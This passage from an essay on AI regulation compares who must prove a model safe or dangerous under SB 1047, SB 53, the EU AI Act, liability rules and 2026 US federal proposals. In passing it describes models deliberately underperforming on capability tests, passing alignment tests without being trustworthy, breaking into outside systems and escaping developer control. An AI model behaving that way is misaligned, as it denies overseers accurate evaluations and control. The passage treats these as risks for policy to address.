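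One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

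The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. Its reviewers treated the survival of Earth and its neighbours as straightforward evidence of safety, but nobody could observe a destroyed Earth, so survivors would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Because a conclusion can hold up even when the argument for it is flawed, the formula needs a separate figure for how likely disaster is when an argument fails.

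The weakest part of the method is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody knows what it should be. Someone who sets it at one in a billion will be as reassured as they were by the original argument. Ord and colleagues reply that such a low figure needs its own justification. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the LHC's safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Asking for that justification seems fair, provided that the demand doesn't apply to everything. They would not apply it to dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for that to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

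The case that a technology is safe is stronger when it has a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

With AI, people disagree about much larger probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But a developer who claims that a risk is very small still has to take the formula into account.

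### Three defaults for products

Regulators of ordinary products have more experience to draw on, and they have chosen very different defaults.

| Products | If nobody proves anything | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the US | No sale | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective |
| Dietary supplements in the US | Sale | The government must show a significant or unreasonable risk |
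| Chemicals in the EU | No sale | The company must register the substance and supply data on it |

Drugs require premarket approval, meaning that the maker may not sell a drug until a regulator accepts its evidence. Congress began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962.

Most dietary supplements go on sale without first being proven safe. In its testimony to Congress, *The Regulatory Framework Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted that it bears the burden of proving that a supplement is dangerous. New ingredients are a partial exception. The maker must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling one and provide evidence that it can reasonably be expected to be safe, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements*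 (2017).

*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the EU chemicals law known as REACH, titles its main rule "No data, no market". When a company registers a chemical, the EU's chemicals agency first checks that the file is complete, not that the data are good or show the substance to be safe. Registration therefore requires less than the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance suggests when it describes the law as making companies prove that their chemicals pose no hazard. In the legal terms introduced earlier, registration is mainly a burden of production, while drug makers also have a burden of persuasion. REACH is stricter about some of the most hazardous substances. The campaign group ClientEarth wants REACH to demand more information at registration and complains that the agency withholds the names of companies that break the registration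 rules.

People have died under both kinds of default. Ephedra, a stimulant that people took to lose weight, shows what can happen when the burden of proof is on the government. According to a Justice Department brief, companies sold it widely and promoted it in the 1980s and 1990s. The FDA banned it only in 2004, ten years after Congress passed the supplement law. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2004), the agency could ban it because its risks outweighed its benefits, without identifying anyone it had hurt. A manufacturer sued anyway, and the case was still in court in 2007.

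Thalidomide is the usual argument for making companies prove a product is safe before they sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children around the world, but few in the United States, where an FDA reviewer kept asking its maker for better evidence. Covid vaccines suggest that waiting for proof can also do harm. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the United States followed nine days later, when the disease was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The delay probably led to some deaths, though fewer than nine days' worth, since doses were scarce and took weeks to work.

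These examples suggest that premarket approval makes most sense when a product could do widespread damage before anyone noticed and the people waiting for it have tolerable alternatives. They cannot show which default is best in general.

### How a safety case works

Regulators of dangerous industries often ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. Britain developed the practice for nuclear plants and other hazardous sites, and extended it to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators then had to explain why their own platforms were safe, as well as follow general rules.

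A safety case for an AI model might start with the claim that releasing it as a chatbot will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and offer as evidence its poor answers on tests written by biologists. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. Perhaps the testers tried less hard than a determined criminal would, or the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. The developer must either weaken the claim or answer each defeater, for example by training the model to do as well as it can on the test. If the developer later lets the model search the internet and run laboratory software, it needs a new case, because the old one covered only a chatbot.

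Ord and colleagues recommended something similar for physics, with one team assessing the risk and another playing devil's advocate.

AI companies have begun to write such arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

Outside reviewers have found much to criticise in what AI companies publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Companies report how models score on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but these scores do not resolve one defeater, or reason to doubt the safety argument, which is that training may have taught the models to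 do well on the tests without making them trustworthy.

### Putting the burden on AI companies

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum on AI safety objected that some people were starting to assume a company could release a model as long as outside evaluators found nothing wrong with it. Under that arrangement, a small team of evaluators has to prove that a model is dangerous, and if they fail, the model is treated as safe, which is an argument from ignorance. The contributor wanted companies to provide evidence of safety instead, and a government body to review it, much as the FDA reviews drugs.

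*Affirmative safety* (2024) turns this idea into a more detailed proposal. Regulators would list the major risks and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that they were below it. Its illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. A developer could use several kinds of evidence:

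- how the model behaves, especially when testers try to make it misbehave
- what happens inside it, for example whether researchers can pick out deceptive models from honest ones that give identical answers
- how the company built it, ideally with mathematical guarantees
- how the company operates, including its security, its safety culture and its plans for emergencies

The model for this is nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can calculate this figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable. The paper concedes that, when it was published, research into how models work internally had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

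The flawed-argument formula makes the limits look even harder to meet. Suppose a developer argues that the risk from biological weapons is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% risk if it is. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, ten times the proposed limit. To get under the limit, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to a little under one in 1,000, which is difficult in a young science.

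### Whether this amounts to a ban

One participant in the 2023 debate said that requiring proof of safety amounted to a ban on AI development, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. If officials did not enforce the requirement literally, he expected them to settle for something useless, such as a 6,000-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or proof that a model never uses a racial slur.

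"Proof" can mean something less than certainty. Another participant preferred the term "burden of evidence", and a release threshold like the one in the previous section can be well above zero. Developers of weaker models can often meet it by showing that their models cannot cause the harm in question. *Affirmative safety* would apply only to highly capable systems.

The objection that this standard amounts to a ban is largely right for the most capable models. If a regulator enforced a limit of one in 100,000 today, it would probably halt them, and supporters should admit this. They can still reply that the halt would end once developers produced the evidence. Calling the limit a ban does not refute it, because whether a halt would do more good than harm depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

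The worry about useless paperwork is harder to answer, because a regulator that cannot judge safety may well end up judging documents instead. A more modest rule could, like REACH, require specified tests and data before release, without requiring the developer to persuade anyone that the risk is below a limit. Companies could meet such a rule now. It would give outsiders test results and data to examine, though it would not show that a model was safe.

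### Whether it favours careless rivals

One sympathetic participant in the debate worried that if strict rules held back a careful company, a careless one might build the most powerful system first.

This is a serious problem for voluntary promises, because a careless company can decline to make them. It is much less of a problem for a law that binds every company in a country, since such a law should hold back careless companies more than careful ones. The same problem arises between countries, where a government that acts alone has to weigh the danger from its own developers against the danger from foreign ones. Cotra argues that companies should slow down on their own where they need to, but that a lasting solution probably requires shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

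She doubts that anyone could write those standards yet. She argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases because there is no shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it or how well that works. She says companies should publish much more evidence, and outside investigators should produce their own by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, rather than only checking the claims companies choose to make.

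Cotra also wants investigators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and outside scientists, who have much less to gain from faster development than company employees, could join the debate. Publication would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies they examined. But companies will insist on keeping some secrets. When METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra, who helped write that account, still thinks a careful reader can interpret the investigation about as well as she can.

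## How AI laws and bills divide the burden

Legislators have begun writing AI laws before scientists agree on what would prove a model safe. Any such law determines, explicitly or implicitly, who must produce evidence, who must persuade whom, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody proves anything. California, the European Union and Washington have answered these questions very differently.

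### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first draft required each developer to decide, before training began, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon that kills many people. A developer that certified this to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but only with safeguards that included a way to shut it down.

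It is hard to exclude a possibility for a model that does not exist yet, and Wiener softened the standard twice. By July, the bill required a developer to have a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others in the industry, the bill required only "reasonable care" to prevent such risks.

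The change from assurance to care was large, because a company can be careful and still have little idea whether its model is safe. Under the July wording, the state's attorney general could have won a case by showing that a developer lacked good grounds for thinking its model safe enough. Under the August wording, he would have had to show that the developer did less than a sensible company would have done, which is harder in a young field where all companies may know equally little about safety. The August amendments also limited his power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

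Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. The objection about size is fair, but it supports covering more models as much as it supports covering none. The objection about settings applies better to a model that screens job applicants than to one that could help design a pathogen, because a terrorist can misuse the second model wherever the developer offers it.

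The companies had most of the empirical evidence. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, makes them publish some of it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But they don't have to convince anyone that a model is safe, and they can release it if nobody proves anything either way. SB 53 therefore imposes something like a burden of production without a burden of persuasion.

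The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this arrangement as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and officials check their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter rules. Much depends on California's early decisions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort the incident reports. The report also recommends that the state develop better evaluators, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

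Some opponents objected even to requiring disclosure. A draft presidential order, leaked soon after SB 53 passed and described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed the law as resting on "purely speculative suspicion". But if companies hold the evidence, a state that had to prove danger before requiring disclosure might never be able to do so. The suspicion has also become less speculative since, because models have broken into outside systems. The law's more serious weakness is that it gives California no clear way to stop a release. A company could honestly publish a reckless framework, follow it, and meet most of the law's requirements.

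### Europe's presumptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more of the work to be done before the sale. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and border control, along with AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles.

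For most of the listed uses, the provider does this premarket assessment itself and needs no official's approval, whereas a drug maker must get approval before selling a drug. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, as do many products that already needed one under older safety laws. If an authority later suspects a problem, it can demand the documentation and investigate.

A provider can make its task easier by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Regulators therefore don't have to judge every system from scratch, and companies know in advance what will count as enough. This also gives the committees that write the standards, on which industry is well represented, much control over how heavy the burden is.

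Those committees ran late. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so that companies would not have to comply before they had standards to follow.

The Act presumes, against the provider, that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may present a sufficiently substantiated argument that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. It can ask for a reassessment after at least six months, but only with new reasons.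 These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Computing power is a crude sign of danger, but it is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. The presumption also puts the burden of explanation on the company that knows the model best. The presumption is less useful when better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The Commission can designate those models too, but it then has to make the case.

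### After someone is hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler lets it overheat and the house burns down. The owner must prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. That could be hopeless for someone who has never seen the code, so the directive helps her in several ways:

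- If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the system was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the system violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if fires are typical of such defects.
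- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter a lot for AI.

These rules deal well with unequal access to evidence. They also don't delay products or give officials a chance to favour one company over another. Companies have some reason to worry that they will have to disclose their files in response to weak claims, although courts must protect trade secrets. The larger limitation is that liability applies only after an injury. It can deter a company from selling a carelessly made boiler controller, but it deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, and it would be useless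 after a catastrophe that left no courts to enforce it.

### Approval without a licensing law

In the United States, the federal government began controlling releases before Congress had decided who should prove AI models safe or dangerous. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic disabled both models.

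The government published neither the order nor its reasons. The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), is an export control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used this power against particular buyers of chips, but never so broadly. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

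The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Commerce could reimpose them if circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for what Axios called a green light to launch more widely.

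The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries about the secrecy, which could let officials give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, hold back a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release.

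These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy makes them hard to rule out. The developer has to satisfy the government without knowing the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer failed because its model was dangerous or because it had annoyed someone. But the arrangement was fast, which is an advantage because a government that learns of an urgent danger cannot always spend months proving it in public. The bills that followed try in different ways to keep that speed while adding rules.

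### Who should have to convince a judge

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The proposal resembles the last version of SB 1047, except that a developer would have to produce its evidence when the Secretary asked instead of waiting for a lawsuit. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

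Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would require the government to go to court before blocking anything. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) adds that officials would have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

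The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone, which is the other loss in the earlier release formula. This omission is probably a smaller obstacle for Commerce than the requirement to show first that a catastrophe is imminent.

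Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the charge that the draft put "too high a burden of proof on Commerce". He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace safety and chemicals. A company that had just lost two models to an unexplained order had reason to want a judge involved, as would any company that feared the same treatment.

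In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should "take it down first" and argue later. He noted that even under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer can respond. He also pointed out that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then have to prove its case with whatever that evaluator found.

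Cimino and Mowshowitz both want courts to act quickly, and both take the risk of government abuse seriously. They disagree about whether people can use the model by default while the judge is deciding. Letting the government briefly stop use of the model on limited evidence, but requiring it to justify the stop at a hearing within days, would give each of them much of what they ask for. If the government were wrong, the developer would lose a few days of sales. Officials could still abuse this power, since even a short stop can be costly and they can threaten one, but they would have to explain themselves to a judge soon afterwards.

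Nobody had introduced the draft in Congress when it leaked. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that would have overridden some state laws, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a new letter on 30 November setting out five kinds of regulation he favours.

### Three federal proposals

By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals before it, none of them yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving states free to pass stronger laws.

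The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, comes closest to drug regulation because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If nobody proved the model safe or dangerous, it would stay off the market. The bill would write that summer's informal practice into law. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* includes critics' complaints that pre-approval slows deployment, makes it harder for new companies to enter the market and concentrates power in regulators. The objection about new companies is weaker if the rule covers only the most advanced models, which few newcomers can afford to build. Concern about regulators' power applies to any licence, although published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect.

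The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Maloy says in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release. But under the draft, the government would do much of the checking. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

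This arrangement would largely solve the problem of access, since the government would no longer depend on what companies chose to disclose. But the government would need enough skilled evaluators, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the arrangement's biggest problem.

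The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the original, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines risk reduction as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the comparison in the release formula. The bill sets no ceiling on risk, so a developer that promised enormous benefits could justify a substantial chance of disaster, which the fixed limits in *Affirmative safety* would not allow.

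The July text also places a burden of proof on the verifiers. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. If models that it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, it loses the licence unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. These rules are a sensible answer to a complaint by Charlie Bullock of LawAI about Anthropic's draft, which had no licensing for evaluators. He expected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it, so the regulator would have to find lax verifiers earlier by checking their work.

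### The measures compared

Most of these measures make the developer produce evidence, since the developer knows the model best. They differ more over who must prove their case and whether a model can be on the market until they do. These rules determine who is harmed when a regulator has too few experts. If developers need approval, the resulting backlog keeps safe models off the market, but if the government has to prove danger, the shortage leaves dangerous models on sale.

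| Measure and status | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade whom, and to what standard | If nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | Developer, through a safety protocol and audits | The attorney general must show a court that the developer broke its duties, including reasonable care | Release |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developer, through disclosure | Nobody must show that a model is safe; the state must prove violations | Release |
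| EU rules for high-risk systems (adopted 2024, with later start dates) | Provider, and sometimes an outside assessor | Provider must show conformity with the Act; following standards creates a presumption | No sale without an assessment |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (in force) | Provider | Provider must persuade the Commission, with substantiated arguments, that its model is an exception | Extra duties apply, but release is allowed |
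| EU Product Liability Directive (for products sold from 9 December 2026) | Claimant first, then the company if the court orders disclosure | Claimant must persuade the court, with help from presumptions that the company can rebut | No compensation |
| US order on two Anthropic models (June 2026, since lifted) | Unclear, since the government published no reasons | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce, to no published standard | No access for foreign nationals |
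| Senate duty of care (under negotiation in September 2026) | Developer, when the Commerce Secretary asks | Developer must show reasonable precautions; the rules for blocking were unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | Evaluators and Commerce | Commerce must persuade a federal judge that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Release |
| MONITOR Act (announced December 2026) | Developer and independent verifiers | Developer must obtain the regulator's approval | No release |
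| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer and government evaluators | Models must meet federal standards; the Secretary may block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | Depends on the federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised since July 2026) | Developer and licensed verifiers | In the July text, verifiers assess whether risk reduction is good enough for benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk | Release, unless the government blocks it |
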